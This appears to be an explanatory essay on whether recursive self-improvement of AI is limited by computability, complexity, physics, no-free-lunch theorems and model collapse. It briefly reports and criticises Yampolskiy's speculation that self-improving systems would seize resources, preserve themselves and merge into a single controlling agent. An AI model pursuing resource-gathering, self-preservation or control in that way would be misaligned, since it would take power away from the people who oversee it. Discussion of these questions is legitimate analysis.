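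This works because the agent knows which combinations of bits can occur. Suppose instead that the inputs are the whole numbers, and a program turns each number n into three bits. The first two are the last two binary digits of n. The third is 1 if some other program Q has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If Q never halts, the third bit is always 0, and the agent can dismiss the teacher after two questions. If Q halts after a billion steps, the two remaining rules disagree on every input from a billion onwards. A procedure that could always tell whether the teacher was still needed would therefore solve the halting problem. Lu proves more generally that working out which combinations can occur, for arbitrary programs of this kind, is at least as hard as the halting problem relative to A. So no general procedure can certify when a teacher may be removed.

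Practical shortcuts can cause serious errors. Lu simulated 600 tasks with 8, 12 or 16 bits, in which nine out of ten inputs came from a restricted set. One agent stopped consulting the teacher once its own predictions no longer changed, and in 32 per cent of trials it was wrong on more than 2 per cent of inputs. An agent that knew the possible combinations learned every rule exactly, after 12 answers on average.

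In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues take an earlier version of Lu's theory to show that, under its assumptions, repeated internal revision cannot produce the "qualitative capability jump" that many accounts of RSI expect. That version encouraged this reading by describing training as the main practical way for systems to reach a stronger class. In the current version, Lu says that finite training data does not establish a move to a stronger class, and that a fixed class "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". The current version is more convincing. A program that plays terrible chess and one that plays perfect chess are in the same class, so a program could improve from the first to the second without leaving it.

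### Rice's theorem and the test for a better program

A self-improving program has to decide which rewrites to keep. According to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length, which is easy to test.

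The proof shows that a test for whether any given program plays perfect chess could also solve the halting problem. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then, if Q halts, plays perfect chess. The new program plays perfect chess if and only if Q halts, so testing it would determine whether Q halts. The same construction works for a test of whether a program is smarter than the current version, if smartness depends only on behaviour.

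Yampolskiy presents Rice's theorem as an obstacle to searching through all possible programs for a better one. He writes that for any arbitrarily chosen program it is impossible to test for a property such as being very intelligent. Rice proved a weaker claim, that no single test is right about every program. A programmer can still prove that a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one in fewer steps. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. A self-improving program could also avoid it by discarding any candidate it cannot assess, though it would miss some good ones.

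In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that any test that always approves or rejects a rewrite is wrong about at least one. They construct a rewrite that runs the test on itself, then answers a set question incorrectly if the test approves it and correctly if the test rejects it. Random choices don't help, because if a test made errors at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, a computer could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would always be correct. Searching a list of proposals for just one good rewrite doesn't help either, because whatever generates the list can run the search procedure and propose a rewrite that defeats it.

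A time limit removes this difficulty. If the test runs a finite number of candidates for at most T steps each, it can find any candidate that scores better within T steps. The contrary rewrite fails because it has to run the whole test inside itself, which takes more than T steps. But a score with a time limit can be misleading. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which each successor solves one more task quickly but loses the ability to solve another at all. With ten tasks, the first program would solve all ten, but too slowly to score. After five rewrites, the measured score would have risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve would have fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

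Another option is to accept a rewrite only with a proof that it is better. If the proof system is sound, this test never approves a bad rewrite, but Moser and colleagues show that it fails to approve infinitely many good ones. Yampolskiy adds Löb's theorem as an obstacle to a program trusting its own proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats Rice's theorem as a constraint on RSI that does not rule it out, and the proof supports no stronger conclusion.

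### Wiedermann's argument from the arithmetical hierarchy

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy, which *Hypercomputation* credits to Stephen Kleene, sorts them by the form of the question. Questions in the class Σ₁ have the form "is there a number for which this checkable condition holds?" "Does this program halt?" is in Σ₁ because it means "is there a step at which this program stops?" Questions in Σ₂ have the form "is there a number n such that this checkable condition holds for every number m?" "Are there only finitely many twin primes?" is in Σ₂ because it means "is there a number n beyond which no m begins a pair of twin primes?" Searching through numbers can confirm a "yes" in Σ₁, but it may never settle a Σ₂ question either way.

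Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound at Σ₂ and calls anything beyond that level superintelligence. He models a thinking system as an endless sequence of finite machines, each of which inherits some states from the one before. Evolution or the environment may determine the sequence, and there may be no program that can generate it. As a whole, such a sequence can do things that no Turing machine can. Since Σ₂ contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, Wiedermann concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would neither solve them nor lead to superintelligence.

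The extra power in this model comes from the choice of the next machine. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. The difficulty is picking the right one, and the model allows a sequence of machines that contains the right choices without explaining how anyone would find them. An upper bound at Σ₂ also doesn't show that people come close to it. They cannot reliably decide whether programs halt, which is only a Σ₁ problem.

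The conclusion also depends on defining superintelligence as the ability to solve a higher class of problems. Good's definition, a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, does not require this ability. According to Yampolskiy, Wiedermann accepts that future machines will solve the problems humans can solve, much faster and more reliably. Machines that did this for all such problems would probably meet Good's definition.

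*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) explains why some experts see the human level as special. By the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited resources can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Such a person could also work through a supercomputer's calculations by hand over billions of years, but nobody would conclude that the person is as capable as the supercomputer. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) raises a related objection. If machines can match human general intelligence but not exceed it, machine intelligence must level off at about the human level, and the arithmetical hierarchy gives no reason to expect this.

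Quantum computers would not change which problems are computable, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, call it a misconception that quantum computers can compute what Turing machines cannot.

### The proof that no program can extend its own abilities

Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction would rule out intentional RSI on any hardware. It assumes that a program cannot solve some problem, and it counts any rewriting the program does to itself as part of solving that problem. This works only if "cannot solve" also applies to every version the program might turn itself into. In that sense, the assumption is false for any problem the program could solve after improving itself.

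For real programs, "cannot solve" usually means that the program's present code cannot solve the problem within some time budget. The contradiction then disappears, because a program that cannot solve the problem now could still solve it later with different code.

For example, suppose a program has one hour to factor each number it receives, but its present method takes ten. It spends 100 hours searching for a better method and finds one that takes half an hour, so it can now meet the limit. It searches only once and then saves 9.5 hours on each number, so it has recovered the 100 hours by the eleventh number. In a sense, the program could always factor the numbers, given 100.5 hours. The proof does not capture the improvement because it does not account for time.

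Yampolskiy also mentions that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving no room for the results. This rules out a complete real-time simulation of the system inside itself. It doesn't prevent a program from reading its code one function at a time and replacing a slow function with a faster one, as human programmers usually do.

### Hard problems and the P versus NP question

Many problems are computable but may take too long to solve. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed "yes" solution that quickly. An example is whether a round trip through 50 given towns can be shorter than 2,000 kilometres. A program can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a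 method that always finds such a route quickly. If P and NP are the same class, such a method exists. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

If P ≠ NP, Yampolskiy argues, some classes of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better solutions will have to come from more hardware instead of greater intelligence. reggieraye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, similarly argues that P ≠ NP would apply to every possible reasoner. That is true, but better algorithms could still help. For example, about 3 × 10^62 different round trips connect 50 towns, far too many to check one by one. A method from the 1960s records the best way to visit each subset of the towns and needs only about 3 × 10^18 steps. Both methods take exponentially more time as towns are added, so P ≠ NP would allow both, and the improvement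 came from a better idea, not from hardware.

P ≠ NP is also a claim about the worst case, so a program may fail on some contrived map and still find the shortest route on nearly every real one. Programs can also get better at finding approximate solutions. If a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct road, a fast method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Other programs often find much shorter routes in practice, but without a guarantee.

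For some problems, however, the guarantee itself has a ceiling. Suppose a program has to satisfy as many conditions as possible, each of the form "a or b or c" with three different yes-or-no variables, any of which may be negated. Setting the variables at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, if P ≠ NP, no program that runs in polynomial time can guarantee any fixed fraction above seven eighths, even when all the conditions can be satisfied. A self-improving program could not raise that guarantee by rewriting itself, although it could still do better on the cases it is given.

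Yampolskiy also points out that solving a smaller problem may not make a larger one easy. If a program could always use the shortest route through some towns to quickly find the shortest route with one more town added, it could start with three towns, add the others one at a time, and so solve the whole problem quickly. If the whole problem is hard, at least some of these steps must be hard too. This argument applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and doesn't rule out a program learning a better method on small problems and using it on large ones.

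### Physical limits

Physics limits every computer, whatever program it runs. Yampolskiy names several physicists who have studied these limits but gives no figures. The table lists four of the best-known results.

| Limit | What it restricts | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10^−21 joules |
| Bremermann | Bits that one kilogram of matter can process per second | 1.4 × 10^50 |
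| Bekenstein | Information in a one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram | 1.6 × 10^42 bits |
| Lloyd | Elementary operations per second by one kilogram of matter | 5 × 10^50 |

Bremermann's and Lloyd's figures both come from dividing the energy in the matter, mc², by Planck's constant, and differ by a factor of four because they count operations differently. Bekenstein's limit covers any arrangement of the mass. For one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, Seth Lloyd estimated a memory of about 10^31 bits, much smaller than Bekenstein's limit. Even a computer with this memory would be impractical, since all the matter would have to turn into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees.

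Present hardware is far below these values. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second on 700 watts and has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the chip and its board weigh about a kilogram, Lloyd's speed limit is about 5 × 10^35 times the H100's speed, and his memory estimate is more than 10^19 times its capacity. An H100 operation does more than one of Lloyd's, but correcting for that would shrink the speed gap by only a few orders of magnitude.

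Landauer's limit is closer. The chip uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the minimum would be about 3 × 10^−18 joules, and the chip uses about 240,000 times that. A computer could in principle get below Landauer's limit by using reversible operations, which erase no bits.

Exponential growth could still cover these large distances. A factor of 5 × 10^35 is about 119 doublings, so a speed that doubled every year would reach Lloyd's limit in about 119 years. Chen and colleagues cite work by Jafari and others on the conditions under which physical and informational limits rule out runaway growth in a finite time. A fixed machine must also run out of improvements eventually, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. But an H100 can hold so many different programs that we can infer almost nothing from this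 limit about how good the best one would be.

Yampolskiy also compares self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine, because he considers intelligence a resource that a system can't physically produce from nothing. But the conservation of energy doesn't determine how many problems a computer can solve per joule. A faster method of sorting a million names, for example, can use far less energy for the same result. Better software can therefore bring large gains on the same hardware. In his longer 2015 paper, Yampolskiy judges that current systems are probably very far from the upper limits. A program that came close to those limits would still look superintelligent to people today, even though it would eventually have to stop improving.

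### Would all self-improving programs end up the same?

Yampolskiy conjectures that if there is a highest possible level of intelligence, self-improving programs will all converge on the same design, whatever design they started with. They would reach that level by different routes, and each would then shorten its code to run faster, until it found the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to be a practical approximation of AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. He calls the convergence idea a theorem in one heading, but describes it as an intuition from a thought experiment.

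Yampolskiy writes that the programs might not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs share the highest level of intelligence, or if the programs are specialists, each adapted to a different environment.

Even if none of these conditions applies, a program that gets faster won't necessarily get shorter, because shorter programs are often slower. A short chess program that searches every line of play would never finish in practice, while a longer one with stored openings and good shortcuts can move in a second. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. The programs also couldn't generally confirm that they had reached the shortest version, because K is uncomputable. The shortest program also depends on the programming language, so two systems written for different machines could each reach the minimum and still have different code.

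Yampolskiy expects goals to converge as well, because almost any system benefits from gathering resources and preserving itself. He speculates that the converged systems would amount to a single agent in control of everything. He also speculates that distant copies could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict the others by simulating itself. But systems that gather resources for different purposes still have different goals, even if they share a design. For example, AIXI's rewards come from its environment, so two copies could be rewarded for different things and compete for the same resources.

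## The no-free-lunch objection to general improvement

Yampolskiy's convergence idea assumes that intelligence has a single scale and that self-improving programs move towards the top of it. Some critics deny that such a scale exists. They argue that "smarter in general" has no meaning, and that a program can only get better at some tasks by getting worse at others. Yampolskiy comes close to this view when he lists the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. He writes that no change is strictly an improvement, and asks how one would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

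Many everyday changes to programs don't look like trade-offs. A chess program that gains a poker module, for example, plays poker better and loses only some storage space. Critics who want a stronger argument cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997.

### Eight rules and one unseen label

Suppose an unknown rule labels each of three inputs 0 or 1. There are eight possible rules, and we can write each one as its three labels in order, such as 010. A learner receives the first two labels and predicts the third. Exactly two rules fit those labels, and they differ on the third. The table compares a learner that repeats the second label with one that reverses it.

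| Labels seen | Rules that fit | Repeating learner is right on | Reversing learner is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Every possible learner is right on four of the eight rules, because its guess in each row matches exactly one of that row's two rules. There are 16 such learners, one for each way to choose the four guesses.

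The general theorem works the same way. Take any finite set of inputs, any training set that leaves out at least one of them, and any learner. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the version for rules without randomness. Averaged equally over all possible rules, the share of unseen inputs that the learner gets wrong is

(c − 1) / c

where c is the number of possible labels. With two labels every learner is wrong half the time, and with ten labels it is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The theorem counts only inputs outside the training set, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad.

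The search theorem concerns methods that look for a good value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another, never at the same point twice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the core of it as the claim that

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A), summed over all functions f,

is the same for every search method A. Here m is the number of evaluations, and Φ is any measure of performance based on the values found. In the small example, a method might look for an input with the label 1. Whatever order it uses, it succeeds on the first look for four of the eight functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and it never succeeds on 000. This is true even if the second choice depends on the first result.

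Some consequences sound absurd. Averaged over all problems, a method that tries to climb towards high values does no better than one that tries to descend. Wolpert also imagines two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on data held back from training. One picks the method that did best and the other picks the method that did worst, yet the two chosen methods predict unseen cases equally well when averaged over all problems.

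### The theorems as an argument against self-improvement

Yampolskiy applies the search theorem to the space of possible minds and argues that a universal search of that space is computationally impossible because we have no information to reduce its size. But we do know something about how programs relate to their scores. Two programs that differ only in the names of their variables behave identically, so any test of behaviour must give them the same score. The theorem's average includes every way of shuffling scores among programs, and most of these would give the two programs different scores. A search that skips such duplicates has a small advantage over one that doesn't, and a program that can find a wasteful loop in its own code has a larger one.

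In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet made the broader argument that the theorem rules out general intelligence. If no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, he reasoned, then intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus, and doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

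Chollet concluded that intelligence is situational, meaning it depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and no writing. He argued that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers and institutions, so improving one brain would accomplish little. No single person can build an AI greater than themselves, and he expected that no single AI could either. He added that bottlenecks hold back self-improving systems such as science, so their progress is roughly linear.

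### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He objected that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possibilities, and used coin flips to explain what "more general" could mean.

Consider a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. It is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession works for many more. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

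(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, the rule's estimate is about two thirds. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule comes close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. It can also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time.

This flexibility has only a small drawback. If the loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, always predicting 50-50 loses exactly 1,000 bits over 1,000 flips. Laplace's rule loses about 846 bits on average on the 73 per cent coin and about 1,004 on a fair coin. Averaging over all possible sequences is the same as flipping a fair coin, so by that standard Laplace's rule is slightly worse than never learning anything. But it loses only about 4 bits more on the fair coin, and over 150 fewer on the 73 per cent coin.

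A person is more general still, because they can notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, while Laplace's rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff induction, at the top of Yudkowsky's list, is an idealised predictor that no computer can run. It considers every program that could have generated the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. Each predictor on the list does well in a wider range of structured environments than the one before, and none does much worse than a 50-50 guess on pure noise.

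Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but replied that three days might be enough, rather than three decades. Humans can walk on the Moon, where their ancestors never lived, because the Moon obeys the same physics as the Earth. Humans also far outperform chimpanzees, although chimpanzees have bodies and environments too, so anyone who argues that superhuman intelligence is impossible must explain why the same argument doesn't rule out human intelligence. AlphaGo Zero is evidence against the claim that a single system cannot surpass a civilisation's work, because it started without any human games and surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days.

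The Go example shows that accumulated culture is no barrier in at least one field. It is less informative about science or engineering, because the rules of Go let a program play millions of practice games and determine with certainty who won each one. Yudkowsky said he was disputing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an intelligence explosion will happen. He cited the exponential growth of the world economy as a counterexample to the argument about bottlenecks, though he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear and blamed human institutions for it.

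Chollet's later position allows for general improvement up to a point. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound".

The same dispute resumed in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports the response of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That claim is too strong if it means that one fixed learner could discover every computable pattern. A universal machine can run any program, but it must first be given the program or find it, and Legg proved that every computable predictor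 fails on some computable sequence.

### What the uniform average contains

Under a uniform average, past observations don't help predict future ones. Someone who has seen a million 1s in a row would have to consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, because the average includes exactly as many sequences that continue with a 0 as with a 1. Nearly all the sequences and rules in the average are as patternless as a record of coin flips.

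Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Any classifier that beats chance can be used to compress the labels. Suppose one gets 60 per cent of a million two-way labels right. The labels can then be recovered from the classifier and a list of its mistakes, and the list takes about 971,000 bits. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than a million bits, so the classifier must almost always take up at least about 29,000 bits. A much shorter classifier will almost never reach 60 per cent, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

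The search theorem also needs a kind of symmetry. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state a sharper version for a finite set of functions. All search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any function's values always gives a function in the set. The set 100, 010 and 001 meets this condition, but the set 000, 001, 011 and 111, in which the values never decrease, does not. In the second set, a method that starts with the third input finds a 1 immediately for three of the four functions, while a method that starts with the first input does so for only one.

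Few sets of functions have the required symmetry, which is closure under permutation. With two labels, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets have it for three inputs, and 2,047 of more than 10^308 have it for ten inputs. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people want to solve in practice are unlikely to have this symmetry.

### Giving simple problems more weight

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform average with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to labellings that shorter programs can produce. They prove that some learner then beats chance if there are enough inputs and it has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of them. The proof uses a learner that predicts 1 if every label so far has been 1. The rule "always 1" is simple enough to keep a fixed share of the total weight however many inputs there are, while the weight of rules that start with a long run of 1s and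 then change shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage over chance may be tiny.

Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If the inputs themselves are easy to describe and the training set is a small random sample, the share of errors on the remaining inputs is at most roughly

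2K / (nθ)

where K is the complexity of the true rule in bits, n is the number of inputs and θ is the fraction used for training. For a rule of 1,000 bits and a million inputs, training on a tenth of them keeps the errors to about 2 per cent, apart from some constants.

The sample needs to be random because a learner can get even a simple rule wrong if it sees only an unrepresentative part of the data. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0, and so be wrong about the other eight. The method also can't run on a real computer, because finding the simplest labelling requires computing an uncomputable quantity. Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating that quantity with ordinary compression programs.

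Wolpert replies that this work only shows that some learners do better under a particular assumed prior, which is consistent with his theorems. Lattimore and Hutter would agree that they make an assumption, but they argue that a preference for simplicity favours no particular type of structure, so one learner can use it for weather, handwriting and chess.

### Do real problems favour simplicity?

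Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data have this kind of structure. They used a standard compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the software needed to unpack it. When they randomly shuffled the contents first, the same method needed 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 gigabytes in the original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. The order of the data therefore has a lot of regularity, and the chance that uniformly random data would compress this well is negligible.

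They also trained neural networks designed for images on non-image data, such as records of airline delays. Each column of the table became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no meaningful connection. The networks still made accurate predictions, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy on new cases. A network built for photographs should have been useless on this data if every specialisation came at the expense of all other tasks.

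Another experiment tests the supposed trade-off. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on the CIFAR datasets, which have 50,000 training images each. The larger networks ViT-B/16 and Swin-B do better on ImageNet, which has more than a million. Goldblum and colleagues mixed the outputs of a small and a large network, penalizing reliance on the large one so that it would contribute only as much as the data justified. The table gives the percentage of test images each learner classified correctly.

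| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin-B | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet with ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet with Swin-B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

Both mixtures are roughly as accurate as the better of their two networks in almost every case. The main exception is the mixture with ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, which falls three points short of GoogLeNet. The mixtures require more computation because they run two networks.

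People chose to collect all of these datasets, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no proof could extend the finding to every dataset. A self-improving program would face problems that people chose or that arise in its environment, so this limitation matters less than it would for a claim about all possible worlds.

### Better learners without a best one

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that Wolpert needs to justify the uniform average to his critics, because adopting it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They still accept a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the average, which is that every fixed procedure that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. In the three-input example, the repeating learner fails on 001 and the reversing learner succeeds.

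Not every improvement is a trade-off. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. By several standards of success, for every computable predictor there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so none is the best.

Legg's contrary sequence gives a simple way to build such a rival. Let p be any predictor, and let s be the sequence that p always gets wrong. The new predictor follows s until the data differ from it, then switches permanently to p. It predicts s perfectly. It also learns every sequence p can learn, if learning means eventually making no more mistakes, because any other sequence must differ from s at some point. On any sequence, it makes at most one more mistake than p. A program could make this change to itself repeatedly without any outside information. Each version would be strictly more general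 than the last, but it would gain only one sequence at a time, which is no use in practice.

### Where a learner's assumptions come from

In his 2020 account, Wolpert says that the no-free-lunch theorems do not advocate a uniform distribution over functions. He uses them mainly to show that a claim about a search method's performance also needs an assumption about which functions the method is likely to meet. Performance depends on both the method's behaviour on each function, which is a property of the method alone, and the probability of meeting that function, which is a property of the world alone. A method works well when the two are "aligned".

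Wolpert warns that it isn't enough to point out that the real world is not uniform. It might be non-uniform in a way that favours a different method, and if we average equally over all possible distributions of problems, every method again performs the same on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighting all the distributions equally also needs a reason. But Wolpert is right that we can't choose a method just from knowing that the world is not uniform.

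The objection applies to how a self-improving program chooses between versions of itself. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search methods. Smith's have usually beaten Jones's, but there are as many possible worlds in which that ranking reverses as in which it continues. Expecting Smith's to keep winning therefore requires an assumption that the future will resemble the past. A program that keeps whichever version scored higher on past tasks relies on the same assumption, and relies on it again if it rewrites its selection procedure and tests the new one on past tasks.

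Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to ask for one assumption about the whole universe. Many standard methods take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules the user considers plausible. Suppose a method picks whichever of a million candidates made the fewest errors on 10,000 random examples. On average, its error rate on new examples from the same source will be at most 2.6 percentage points above the best candidate's. This holds whatever the source is, but if all the candidates are bad, the method will pick a bad one. The user still has to justify the choice of candidates, which will require further assumptions, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have solved the philosophical problem of why the past should be a guide to the future.

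Data can correct some assumptions but not others. Yudkowsky compares a predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent probability with one that follows Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Both start at 73 per cent. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the second predictor's estimate will have fallen to about 13 per cent, while the first's will not have changed. A program that can rewrite itself could replace the fixed rule, provided it keeps track of its mistakes and has a better rule to try.

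Programmers give a learner its first assumptions, and training can give it much stronger ones. Goldblum and colleagues had versions of the language model GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 binary symbols, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36. Sequences from untrained models averaged about 98.00, a statistically clear but very small difference. Sequences from the largest model averaged 46.34 after it was trained on human text.

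## The argument that training on one's own output must degrade

GPT-2 learned its preference for patterned sequences from human text. Suppose instead that one model wrote the training text for a second, the second wrote it for a third, and so on. Every model after the first would learn about the world only from what its predecessor wrote. Researchers who have built such chains report that the models lose variety and accuracy over the generations, which they call model collapse.

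The bound on K implies only that a closed program cannot gain much information, but if collapse is unavoidable, the program will end up worse than it started. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, presented a proof that collapse must happen as training data become increasingly self-generated. He concluded that the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence like the one Good described, is not near unless AI systems adopt different methods.

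### A chain of copies

Zenil describes each model by the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. Let Qₜ be these probabilities in generation t, and let P be the probabilities in some outside source, such as human text. The next model learns from a mixture of the two:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

The weight αₜ is the share of training data that comes from outside. If it is 0.1, the current model generates the other 90%. If it is always 0, the loop is closed and all the training data is model-generated.

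In a closed loop with unlimited data and perfect training, nothing changes. Language models usually train by minimising the average of −log R(x), where R(x) is the probability that the new model R gives to a training example x. When the examples come from the old model Q, this average equals

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The new model cannot affect H(Q), the entropy of the old model's output. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the old model gives heads a probability of 70 per cent for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the new model will too.

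Real training sets are finite, and this is why a chain of models loses diversity. Suppose each model simply copies the frequencies in N examples from its predecessor. Let V be the probability that two random outputs differ, so V is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. Two random outputs of the new model trace back to the same one of the N examples with probability 1/N, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they differ with the old probability. On average, then,

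new V = (1 − 1/N) × old V

With 1,000 examples per generation, the chain loses a thousandth of its diversity each time, and about 37 per cent is left after 1,000 generations. With a million examples per generation, it loses only about 0.1 per cent over the same 1,000 generations. Rare outputs tend to disappear first. An output that the model produces one time in 500 has about a 14 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 examples, and if it doesn't appear there, no later model in the chain can produce it.

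The other failure is random drift. If a fair coin lands heads 516 times in 1,000 flips, the next model starts from 51.6 per cent, and nothing pulls it back towards a half. Zenil's January version describes the result as a random walk limited only by the range of possible outputs. In the copying model, drift and loss of diversity are parts of the same process, because the average squared distance that the probabilities move equals the diversity lost. After 1,000 generations of 1,000 flips, the share of heads will typically be about 40 percentage points away from a half.

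Eventually the chain settles on a single output and repeats it forever. The probability that a given output is the one that remains equals its initial share, so a common error is more likely to survive than a rare correct output. This is the same process as genetic drift, by which small populations lose gene variants through chance alone.

### The two claims that Zenil withdrew

The January version claimed that degeneration is inevitable if the outside share αₜ tends to zero, and that methods which search for short programs can avoid it by "escaping the data-processing inequality". A later version, *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), withdraws both claims as too strong.

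The first correction follows from the equation for the mixture. Subtracting P from both sides and repeating the step gives

Qₜ − P = βₜ(Q₀ − P), where βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)…(1 − αₜ₋₁)

βₜ is the fraction of the initial error that remains after t generations. If the outside share is αₛ = 1/(s+2), then βₜ = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1), so the error shrinks towards zero. If the share falls faster, as αₛ = 1/(s+2)², then βₜ = (t+2)/(2(t+1)), so more than half of the initial error remains after any number of generations.

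| Generations | Error left with αₛ = 1/(s+2) | Error left with αₛ = 1/(s+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The outcome depends on whether the outside shares add up to infinity. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.645.

The table leaves out sampling noise. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still vanishes with finite samples if Nₜαₜ, the expected number of outside examples in generation t, also grows without limit. In their example, Nₜ = (t+2)², so generation 1,000 trains on about a million examples, of which about 1,000 come from outside. The number of outside examples keeps growing even as their share of the data shrinks.

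If the training set stays the same size, the January claim is correct in this model, because the number of outside examples per generation then falls towards zero and diversity falls with it. A small but constant supply of outside examples prevents this. By the revision's formula for the squared error, 10 outside examples in every 1,000 preserve about 95 per cent of the outside source's diversity in the long run, and one in 1,000 preserves about two thirds.

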